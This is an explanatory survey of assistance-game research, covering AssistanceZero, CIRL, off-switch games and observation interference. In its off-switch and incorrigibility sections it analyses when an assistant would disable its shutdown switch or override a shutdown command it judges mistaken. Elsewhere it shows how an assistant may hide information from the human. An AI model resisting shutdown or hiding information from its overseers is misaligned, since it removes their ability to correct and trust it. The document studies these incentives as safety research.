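The AssistanceZero algorithm separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can work out exactly what follows from each move, but an assistant can't because it doesn't know the house's blueprint or what the human will do next. AssistanceZero's network therefore produces four outputs from the history of the game: promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the human's next action, and a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house.

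To choose an action, the program simulates many continuations. At each step, it picks an assistant action that looks good or that it has rarely tried, draws a human action from the network's prediction, and works out the new state of the house. It estimates the reward by averaging over the network's prediction of the blueprint. When it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, it uses the network's estimate of future reward to update the values of the actions that led there. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the human's actual moves and the true blueprint.

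The researchers tested the assistants on 1,000 games with new houses and a simulated human.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO, best version | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

After training, AssistanceZero did just as well using its network alone, without search. Its advantage over PPO therefore came from how it had learned, rather than from extra computation during the game.

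### Which simulated human?

These results depend on the simulated human, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They trained two to build houses as well as possible, adding some randomness to one to approximate Boltzmann rationality. They trained three to imitate recordings of five people playing 18 games. The other three combined imitation with search to pursue the goal while staying close to what people do.

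At least in this game, Boltzmann rationality described people poorly, though it was a convenient assumption. The reward-maximising models predicted real people poorly and completed 99 to 100 per cent of a house in ten minutes, whereas people completed 80 per cent. The best imitation model predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it completed only 41 per cent. The best combined model predicted almost as well and completed 75 per cent. The combined models also produced the most helpful assistants, and the reward-maximising models the least helpful.

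The researchers then gave 16 people an AssistanceZero assistant trained with the best combined model. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

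In the 2016 paper on CIRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal human policy depends only on the state, θ and the assistant's belief. *AssistanceZero* wrongly leaves out the assistant's belief when it cites this result to justify a human policy that ignores the history of the game.

A small example shows why the human has to take that belief into account. A human and an assistant serve ten identical plates, one after another. The assistant adds tomato sauce or pesto to each plate. The sauce the human wants earns 10 points, and the other loses 10. At the start, each sauce is equally likely to be the one the human wants. While the assistant adds the sauce, the human either garnishes the plate, which earns 1 point, or holds up the tomato sauce, which earns none. Each plate leaves the kitchen immediately, so the state is always the same.

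The human does best by holding up the tomato sauce during the first plate if they want it, and garnishing otherwise. From the second plate on, the assistant knows the sauce, so the human always garnishes. The sauces earn 90 points on average and the garnishes 9.5, for a total of 99.5. A human who looks only at the state and θ can't stop signalling, because the state hasn't changed. If they want tomato sauce, they hold up the bottle ten times. The average total is then 95, the best any policy of this kind can do.

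The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, since AssistanceZero only has to find a best response to a given model of the human. The researchers did give their human models a memory, and the best imitation model predicted people's actions less accurately without it.

Other wrong assumptions can do harm. In simulations in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), an assistant that did not account for the human still learning sometimes left them worse off than having no assistant. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* shows that when the human and the assistant see different things, the assistant can have a reason to interfere with what the human observes if the human is Boltzmann-rational.

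### Whether to accept being switched off

The assistant's model of the human matters most when the human wants to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest such case. The assistant is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the assistant only has a belief about it. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows the action or switches the assistant off.

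Suppose the assistant thinks that U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the assistant waits and the human is rational, the human allows only the good action, so waiting is worth 8. The assistant's incentive to leave the switch alone is the difference, 4. In general it is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks that U could be either above or below zero. The human's decision is useful information, and waiting for it costs nothing in this game.

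Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e. If e exceeds one third, this is less than 4, and the assistant does better by disabling the switch. If the assistant were certain that U is 10, any chance of human error would make disabling the switch better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

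For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's permission depends on U, and C is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. The incentive therefore grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how well the human can tell good actions from bad ones. It shrinks when the assistant expects the human to overrule a guess that seems clearly right.

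In the paper's simulations, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make the assistant as uncertain as possible. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were another source, the assistant might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

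### When the true goal is missing from the prior

All of this assumes that the assistant's belief is right given the evidence. Bayes' rule can't repair a prior that gives the true goal zero probability, because multiplying zero by a likelihood still gives zero. An assistant that only considers soup and salad will become increasingly confident in one of them while the human tries to make a stew. In the off-switch game, if the assistant gives no probability to U being negative, it gains nothing from letting a rational human decide. If it also thinks that the human sometimes makes mistakes, it has an incentive to disable the switch.

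*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works this out for a programming error. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer got a sign wrong and the assistant calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it calculates a value above 1 for both values of θ. In 5 per cent of cases, the program is faulty and θ is 1, so the outcome is worth −50 and contributes −2.5 to the average. The other outcomes are worth at most 2, so the average is negative for every human policy.

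Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty assistant is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but no value of θ would make shutting down the better choice, so it treats the command as a human mistake.

Carey then considers an assistant with a hard-coded rule to obey the command. The human can order the safe action and shut the assistant down if it disobeys, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. The problem returns if the assistant can avoid situations in which the command is available. Compensating the assistant for the reward it loses by shutting down works only if avoiding these situations lowers its reward, since even a tiny gain is enough to make it avoid them.

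Checking the model against the human's behaviour isn't a complete safeguard either. Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an assistant should obey for a while, test how well its model predicts the human's orders, and keep obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey describes an assistant that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. Because it sees the two as the same action, it perfectly predicts the human's choice every time, and then performs the bad one forever. Carey prefers a small shutdown module whose code programmers can verify, and which works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

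Researchers disagree about how much this counts against assistance games. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Milli and colleagues saw an assistant's refusal to obey a mistaken shutdown command as a feature, while Carey saw it as a bug. Defenders say the car is right to ignore the toddler. They also point out that an assistant with a correct model has strong reasons to keep learning before it does anything drastic. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* accepts that a wrong model is a problem, but replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly.

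This reply is partly right, but an off switch is meant for exactly the cases in which people have implemented something wrongly. The important question is how large an error the assistant can have and still respond to correction, and some defenders concede that the margin may be narrow. Uncertainty about the wrong thing doesn't widen that margin. For example, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is unsure of humanity's favourite colour but certain that it should fill the universe with paperclips in that colour. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning at all, or might not be certain that what it learns is what people prefer.

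In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as primarily a tool for analysis. He said that building current systems as solutions to them would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough for systems that could pose such a threat. AssistanceZero has since shown that a network can track useful probabilities over a very large set of goals. But its test houses came from the same collection as its training houses, so the experiment gives little evidence about how an assistant would perform when its human wants something its designers never considered.

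*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) relies less on the assistant's estimate of what people want. It gives the assistant several reward functions in a strict order of priority. The assistant considers the reward for its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out actions such as resisting shutdown or tampering with its own reward.

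## When human and assistant each see only part of the world

In the games so far, the human and the assistant both saw the full state, and only θ was hidden. Real assistants and the people they help rarely both see everything. An assistant that searches the web may read hundreds of pages and give the human one paragraph, while the human knows things about their own computer and plans that the assistant doesn't. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell ask what an assistant with exactly the human's goal would do when each sees only part of the state. They find that it sometimes hides information from the human, and that doing so makes the human better off.

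### What each player sees

A partially observable assistance game (POAG) is a CIRL game with a set of possible observations for each player and a rule

O(o_H, o_A | s′, h, a)

for the probability that the human observes o_H and the assistant observes o_A after their actions h and a have led to state s′. Each player's policy now depends on that player's own past observations and actions. Because the rule includes the actions, each player can influence what the other sees. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, use a closely related two-player model for recommendation engines and other adaptive software.

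The coordinator approach of Nayyar and colleagues still reduces this game to a single planning problem, but the hidden state now includes private histories, and a prescription must specify an action for each one. Suppose the human has two actions and gets one private yes-or-no observation per step. After three steps there are 8 possible histories and 2⁸ = 256 prescriptions. After ten steps, the number of prescriptions has 309 digits. A CIRL game with two goals and two actions has only four prescriptions at every step.

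A POAG with only one possible θ is an ordinary two-player Dec-POMDP, so finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard in general. Bernstein and colleagues also proved that with three or more players, the problem stays this hard even if the players' combined observations always reveal the state. The difficulty comes from the information being split among the players, even if none of it is missing. Sharing information makes the problem easier. If the players tell each other everything after a fixed delay, their private histories never grow longer than that delay, and if they share everything immediately, the game becomes a POMDP.

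### What counts as interference

To define when an assistant is hiding something, we need a way to compare signals. One signal is at least as informative as another if a fixed, possibly random procedure can produce the second from the first without knowing the state. A temperature reading is more informative than the words "warm" or "cold" because anyone can work out the right word from the reading but can't recover the reading from the word.

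An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give the human a strictly more informative signal. Requiring equal effects excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as when an assistant doesn't report a fire because it is busy putting it out.

Often the best assistant has no reason to interfere with what the human sees. In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing, worth 0. The assistant can switch on error logs with no loss of value. Without logs, the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. With logs, the human runs it only when the installation worked, which raises the average to 0.5, so the optimal assistant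 switches them on and reports its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs and can give it a reason to hide error messages.

### A shorter list that tells the human more

The answer changes when the assistant knows something that the human doesn't. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors that has ten versions. The human gets a reward of 1 for choosing a version that is both available and compatible with the other software on the machine, and 0 otherwise. The human can see from the list which versions are available, but only the assistant sees which are compatible, and it can only remove versions from the list before the human reads it.

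The assistant can strike any combination of the ten versions from the list, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 options. All of them except striking nothing are observation-interfering, because anyone with the full list could produce the shortened one, but not the reverse.

All combinations of availability and compatibility are equally likely, except that at least one version is always both available and compatible. That leaves 4¹⁰ − 3¹⁰ = 989,527 cases. If the assistant strikes nothing, the human can only pick an available version and hope. There are 1,023 possible lists, and for each one the chosen version is compatible in 2⁹ = 512 cases, so the human succeeds with probability

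1,023 × 512 / 989,527 ≈ 0.53

If the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions from the list, every remaining version works and the human always succeeds. So every optimal policy pair involves interference, even though the two players want the same thing. They don't need a secret code, because the human just picks a version from the list, as they would if the assistant hadn't changed it.

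This reason to interfere disappears if the assistant has no private information. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies then involves no interference. If the assistant interferes in an optimal pair, it could show the full signal instead. The human knows everything the assistant knows, so they can work out what it would have hidden, disregard that information and act as before.

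The assistant's reason to interfere also disappears if it can send the human everything it has observed. It could then show the full list and add that versions 3 and 7 will work. The theorem assumes that sending messages takes no time or effort and that the human understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect neither assumption to hold reliably in practice, so they think interference will matter even for assistants that can send text messages.

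### When more information helps a team

A single decision-maker never loses by getting free information, because they can always ignore it. The CUDA example is consistent with this rule, even though the human does better with the shorter list, because neither list is more informative than the other. A human who knows the assistant's policy can learn from the short list which available versions are compatible, which the full list doesn't show. But the short list leaves out which incompatible versions are available.

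Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. An assistant's policy interferes if another policy would have the same effects on the state and the reward but give more information to a human who knows the assistant's policy. They prove that every POAG has an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference. At each step, they pick the optimal assistant policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state. If that policy interfered, a more informative policy with the same effects would leave the human even less uncertain. That policy would also be optimal, since the human could discard the extra information, which contradicts the choice of the first policy.

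The individual actions in such a policy may still interfere. Suppose a display shows a random number below zero when it is cold and above zero when it is warm, and the assistant can overwrite the number with its own estimate of the temperature. Setting the display to 12 whatever the weather would destroy information, but setting it to 12 when the assistant's estimate is 12 adds information.

Similar results hold for games in which the players receive their information before they act. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, worked out when one way of informing the players is better than another. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) applies this theorem to an off-switch game in which each player may see only part of the state. More information never lowers the payoff of a pair that plays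 optimally. In one game about running a piece of code, telling the human the exact version number of their operating system, instead of only its first digit, raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Being able to send more messages can't lower the best payoff either, since the players can leave the extra messages unused.

Here, the players have "less information" when noise is added to each player's observations separately, though the noise may depend on a shared coin flip. Without this restriction the theorem would be false, because noise that depends on both players' observations could copy what the assistant saw into what the human sees, which might help the pair do better.

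The theorem also requires the players to use the information well. Garber and colleagues show that if the human ignores what the assistant's choice to wait reveals, giving the human more information can make the pair do worse. The theorem requires shared interests too. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games, including those with a common payoff, in which more information benefits everyone. When interests compete, public information can hurt all the players. For example, two neighbours may be willing to insure each other against fire until both learn whose house will burn.

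### Finding out what the human prefers

An assistant may also interfere because the human has private information. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a human chooses between two machines for a small computing job, and the assistant later chooses a machine for a big one. The human strongly prefers either machines with graphics processors (GPUs) or ones with ordinary processors (CPUs), and mildly prefers one of two CPU brands. The assistant knows neither preference. A good choice is worth 1 for the small job and 10 for the big one.

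Suppose both machines available for the small job are CPU machines, one of each brand. A human who maximises immediate reward picks their favourite brand and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about GPUs, so it guesses on the big job and earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the assistant instead labels one of the machines as a GPU machine, the human's choice reveals whether they prefer CPUs or GPUs. The human now gets the right brand only half the time, but the assistant always gets the big job right, so the average total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

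This is interference at the level of the whole policy, because the human gets a false description without gaining any new information. It doesn't contradict the theorem, since another optimal pair doesn't use the false label. In that pair, the human picks the first machine if they prefer GPUs and the second if they prefer CPUs, regardless of brand. This also averages 10.5, but the players would have to agree on the code beforehand, and the human would have to ignore which machines they were actually choosing between.

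A channel from the human to the assistant removes the incentive, since the human can then state the preference. Messages from the assistant to the human don't remove it, and neither does taking away the assistant's private information. With channels in both directions, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference of either kind, even if the human takes everything at face value. Emmons and colleagues agree that an assistant with one decision to make could ask, but they have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden. Even for such an assistant, asking one question about GPUs seems better than using a false label.

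### Making the choice easier

A Boltzmann-rational human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, gives the assistant a reason to interfere even when neither player has a secret. Suppose the human has to choose between two options for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual page, from which the human learns which option is better and by how much, or a short summary from which they learn only which is better. With β = 1, the average rewards are

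full page: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

A perfect chooser would get 4 either way. With the full page, nearly all the loss comes from cases where the better option is worth only 1. In those cases, the human picks the wrong option 27 per cent of the time. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by noting that people can easily misread a long page, but their calculation includes no penalty for reading more. The human in the model becomes careless after learning how little is at stake.

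More erratic humans do better with the full page. At β = 0.5, they earn 3.71 with the full page and 3.52 with the summary. When the human chooses almost at random, the gain over guessing is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the options. That square averages (49 + 1)/2 = 25 with the full page and is 4² = 16 with the summary. The summary is better for sufficiently reliable humans, as long as the extra detail never changes which option is best. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) contains a similar example with three states, in which full disclosure lowers the average reward of a noisy chooser by 2/561.

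In the manual-page example, messages between the players can't remove this incentive, because neither has anything to tell the other. The incentive shrinks towards zero as β grows and disappears only for a human who makes no mistakes. Its practical importance is uncertain, since Boltzmann rationality described people poorly in the Minecraft experiment.

### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which the human can't choose a product that the assistant hides. There are five products, each with two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product is worth the sum of its qualities. The human sees one quality of every product. The assistant sees the other quality of some products and hides a fixed number of products from the human. The human then chooses among the rest based on the quality they can see, with Boltzmann noise. The assistant's best policy is to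 hide the products with the lowest estimated worth, counting any quality it can't see as 0.5.

The researchers averaged results over 30,000 simulated games for each setting. When the assistant saw the second quality of two products and the human chose almost at random, hiding four of the five products worked best because the assistant was effectively choosing for the human. With more reliable humans, hiding a few products passed on what the assistant knew, but hiding too many kept the human from using their own knowledge. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing, and hiding became more useful as the assistant's private information increased.

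In the extreme cases, the average payoffs follow from simple formulas.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second qualities, human never errs | Assistant sees all five, human never errs | Assistant sees all five, human almost random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could tell the human all five of its numbers, a human who never makes mistakes would average 1.48. Hiding products recovers more than half of what the pair loses by not talking.

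### Why a shared goal doesn't make the assistant transparent

A shared payoff gives the assistant a reason to produce good outcomes, but no separate reason to show the human how it produced them. If the assistant removes seven versions from a list, the human can't tell from the list whether it removed them because they won't work or because they earn the assistant's manufacturer no commission.

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, so that things they consider 70 per cent likely are true about 70 per cent of the time. Interference can leave such a human less certain, but not systematically wrong. The human doesn't need to know the exact policy if they have well-calibrated probabilities for the policies the assistant might be following, though few users of a real assistant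 have even those.

Forbidding assistants to hide anything would make them less effective when they can't explain themselves. In the CUDA example, it would cut the success rate from 100 to 53 per cent. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could have assistants disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. That would help if the assistant's policy is fixed, but if the policy changes from one game to the next, the human also has to know how the assistant learns.

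## When human and assistant both learn by repeated play

The optimal pairs described so far depend on an agreement the human and assistant make before the game starts. People rarely have such agreements with their machines. They try something, see what the machine does and adjust, while the machine may be adjusting to them.

### Two buttons without labels

Suppose the human wants soup or salad with equal probability and can press a left or a right button. The assistant sees which button the human presses and makes one of the two dishes. Both players get 1 if it is the dish the human wants and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average payoff for some of their policies.

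| Human's policy | Assistant reads left as soup, right as salad | Assistant reads left as salad, right as soup | Assistant always makes soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left for soup, right for salad | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Left for salad, right for soup | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

There are again two optimal pairs, each with its own code, and both give the same reward. If the players use different codes, every meal is wrong. The bottom right cell is also a Nash equilibrium. If the assistant ignores the buttons, the human gains nothing by using them, and if the human always presses left, the assistant gains nothing by paying attention to the buttons.

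In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems like this one. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

Some games, unlike the one with two buttons, have an odd option that lets strangers coordinate without a convention. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) discusses a game in which two players score only if they choose the same lever. A match on any of several interchangeable levers scores 1, and a match on the single odd one scores 0.9. Players who have never met should choose the odd one, because choosing at random among, say, nine interchangeable levers would produce a match only one time in nine.

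A picture of a bowl on one of the buttons would also solve the problem, and in many real tasks the actions already mean something. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot build one of two block shapes. For shape A, the human's next block has to go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 0.2 and assumes that the human builds as if alone. A block at the side then raises A only to

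0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3

so the robot goes on to build B, and the human has no move that would stop it. But a human who wants B and thinks about the robot will put the block on top, since nobody who wants A would do that. A robot that expects this can read a block at the side as A. For a class of games with this sort of asymmetry, the paper proves that one round of such reasoning reaches an optimal equilibrium, so the players don't need to learn a code by trial and error.

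### Learning a code by trial and error

With unlabelled buttons, even very simple learners can develop a code. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes a learning rule using urns. The human has an urn for each recipe, which starts with one ball for each button. The assistant has an urn for each button, which starts with one ball for each recipe. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If the meal is right, each adds another ball of the same kind.

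Suppose the first success comes when the human presses the left button for soup and the assistant makes it. The human is now more likely to press left for soup, and the assistant is more likely to make soup after left. The chance that the next meal is right rises only from 50 to 51.4 per cent, but each success makes further successes more likely. Hu and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Argiento and colleagues that with two recipes and two buttons, the players eventually arrive at one of the two perfect codes. The players don't need to know that they are playing with somebody else.

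Hu and colleagues proved that with more recipes, the same rule can get stuck on a code in which some recipes have several buttons while others share one. With three recipes and three buttons, the human might use two buttons for soup and the remaining one for both salad and stew. The assistant then always gets soup right but has to guess between salad and stew, so a third of all meals are wrong.

Which equilibria learners reach also depends on how they learn. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) studies learners that repeatedly adjust their policies in the direction that improves their payoff. An equilibrium is strict if every choice in it is better than all the alternatives. Both perfect button codes are strict, but ignoring the buttons is not, because the human could press either one without lowering the payoff. The paper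 proves that two standard families of methods converge to a strict equilibrium in which each type of sender has its own signal, if they start close enough to it. In experiments, all four algorithms tested, including PPO, reliably found such equilibria, but they were unreliable when the only equilibrium was mixed. The three-recipe code with the shared button isn't strict, yet urn learners can settle on it, so a result about one learning rule may not hold for another.

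Learning is harder when both players are learning, because each is part of the other's environment. When the human's habits were fixed, all of the assistant's observations remained good evidence, but if the human is also learning, old observations may come from a code the human has since dropped. Suppose the players start with opposite codes, and after each wrong meal both switch to the code that would have worked. Their codes will be opposite again, so every meal will be wrong. If only one of them switched, the next meal would be right.

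### The online assistance game

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game of T rounds. Before it starts, nature fixes a sequence of reward parameters θ₁, …, θ_T. Each round t is the short game described earlier. The human sees θₜ and acts, then the assistant, which sees only the action, replies. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

In a CIRL game θ stays the same, but here it can change every round, as a family's wishes for dinner can. Over time, the assistant can learn how to respond to each of the human's actions. It sees the reward for the response it chose, but not the rewards other responses would have brought. The human knows θₜ and can work out the reward for every combination of actions. In a CIRL game, showing the assistant its reward could reveal θ, but here the assistant sees the reward only after it has acted, and θ may be different in the next round.

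Assistance regret measures how well the two do together:

R_T^α = α · max over (π_H, π_A) of Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σₜ r(π_Hᵗ, π_Aᵗ; θₜ)

The first sum is the total reward a fixed pair of policies would have earned over the whole sequence, maximized over all such pairs. The second sum is what the players earned with the policies they used in each round. The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the best pair's reward they should match. If regret grows more slowly than T, the players' average reward in the long run is at least α times the best fixed pair's average.

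The algorithms in the paper achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. In the two-button game, the best pair gets every meal right, so the players must eventually get at least 63 per cent right. This rules out the equilibrium in which they ignore the buttons and get 50 per cent, but not the three-recipe code with the shared button, which gets 67 per cent.

### Choosing a menu of replies

With N possible values of θ, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. Ten goals and four actions per player give the 268 million pairs mentioned earlier. Most of this number comes from the human's policies, which the players don't need to search, because the assistant's replies determine the best human action for each θ.

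The assistant's policy works like a menu with one line for each human action, and each line states the assistant's reply. A human with a given θ picks the best line, so a menu S is worth

V_θ(S) = max over (h, a) in S of r(h, a; θ)

Adding a line to an unfinished menu never makes it worse, but it helps less if the menu already has many good lines. For example, a soup line is valuable on an empty menu but adds nothing if the menu already has an equally good one. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and fast methods can approximately maximise them.

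A fast method is necessary because the number of menus also grows quickly, from 256 when each player has four actions to about 10²⁶ when each has twenty. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore let each line hold a weighted mixture of replies. Standard optimisation methods can adjust the weights gradually, and a random draw then turns each mixture into a single reply.

The draw is where some of the reward can get lost. Suppose there are four buttons, and each gives a weight of ¼ to making stew. The weights add up to 1, so the optimisation counts stew as fully available. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one button produces stew is only

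1 − (3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.68

With more buttons and equally small weights, this chance falls towards 1 − 1/e but never below it. The paper's rounding method keeps at least 1 − 1/e of the value on average.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, assuming RP ≠ NP, because the problem includes maximum coverage as a special case. If the human's buttons serve only as signals and each assistant reply is right for a certain set of goals, then players with k buttons want k replies that together cover as many goals as possible. Feige proved in 1998 that doing better than 1 − 1/e on maximum coverage is NP-hard, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this result to repeated games.

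### A steady human and a quick assistant

A good menu is useful only if both players follow it. In the paper's solution, the human uses the past values of θ to work out what a central planner choosing both policies would do, then plays the human's half. The assistant can't do this calculation because it never sees θ. Instead, it runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action. Each algorithm learns from the rewards which reply works best and can switch replies quickly.

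Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the regret of the two players together is at most

R_T^α(planner) + R_T^track(assistant; S) + δT

The first term is the regret the players would have if the planner controlled both. The second is the assistant's tracking regret, which is what it loses compared with an assistant that switches to the right policy each time the planner changes its plan. S is a limit on the number of plan changes, and δ is the probability that the planner exceeds it.

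If the human changed code every evening, the assistant would always be learning yesterday's code. The planner's algorithm therefore usually keeps its current weights, and it reuses the same random numbers for every draw, so the menu can change only when the weights do. The number of changes then grows roughly like √T. An assistant that has to track S changes loses about √(TS), which gives

√(T · √T) = T^(3/4)

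When T is one million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, or 3 per cent of the rounds, not counting logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of actions.

The players have different roles because they have different information. The human can calculate a good code without trying it, while the assistant has to try replies and see what payoff they earn. A change of code is therefore harder for the assistant to adjust to than for the human. The player who changes strategy less acts much like the leader in a Stackelberg game. When the payoff is shared, the assistant loses nothing by following, because the leader's best outcome is also the follower's.

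The regret can fall to about √T if, before the game, the players agree on a random string of human actions and a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies. When the plan changes, the human plays the string as an alert and then spells out the new policy. If each player has four actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the alert takes 20 rounds and the policy takes four. The human's actions in those 24 rounds are unrelated to what they want. In general, no algorithms can make regret grow more slowly than √T, but it is not known whether players can reach this rate without agreeing on anything in advance.

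These rates describe the long run, which may take a very large number of rounds to reach. The bounds contain a constant that the paper doesn't specify. If it is 1 and each player has four actions, the T^(3/4) bound guarantees nothing until the players have played more than ten billion rounds, and the √T bound guarantees nothing until they have played more than ten million. Actual learning could be much faster, since these are worst-case bounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that their dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

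### When wishes depend on earlier meals

The guarantees require an oblivious sequence of preferences, meaning one that nature fixes before the first round. They fail if an adaptive adversary chooses each θ after seeing the earlier rounds.

Suppose there are ten recipes and nine buttons, and the buttons serve only as signals. The adversary knows both algorithms and the history, so it knows how likely each player is to use each policy, but not which policies they will randomly choose next. For a recipe to succeed more than half the time, there must be a button that the assistant answers with that recipe more than half the time. The assistant can favor only one recipe this way for each button, so at least one of the ten recipes has no such button. The adversary picks that recipe, and the players get at most half their meals right on average.

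A fixed pair that leaves out the rarest recipe would have got at least 90 per cent right. Lowering the target to 63 per cent of that still leaves it at 57 per cent or more, so regret still grows in proportion to T. The players have difficulty because they randomise separately. If they could secretly draw one recipe for both to leave out in each round, they would get 90 per cent right whatever the adversary did.

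Most people don't try to confuse the cook, but their wishes can still depend on earlier meals. Somebody who has had soup three nights in a row may well want salad, so the sequence of wishes isn't fixed in advance. The theorem doesn't cover this case. The benchmark also becomes harder to interpret, because a different pair of policies would have led to different meals and therefore to different wishes.

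### Can a person play the human's part?

The theorem allows the assistant to use any algorithm with low enough tracking regret, but it requires the human to run an elaborate optimisation over all past preferences, which people don't do in everyday decisions. It shows that two cooperating programs can learn to work together efficiently, but it doesn't guarantee that an assistant will do well with an ordinary person.

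Part of the result still holds if the human sticks to a habit, because the assistant can then learn the best reply to each action without having to track changes in the human's behaviour. But the habit limits how good the outcome can be. If the human always presses left, half the meals will be wrong however well the assistant learns. The 63 per cent guarantee depends on the human choosing a good code.

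The human in the online game knows the reward for every combination, but people may also still be learning what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a simulated human learns over 50 rounds which of four options gives the most reward, and an assistant sees the human's requests but not the rewards. One simulated human repeats a request after a success and switches at random after a failure. This is a poor way to learn alone, but it lets the assistant infer from each request whether the previous choice succeeded. An assistant that knew this rule raised the human's total reward by 3.75, while one that assumed the human already knew the best option lowered it by 1.97. When the simulated human was the strongest solo learner, even an assistant with the right model slightly lowered the reward, which the paper attributes to imperfect training.

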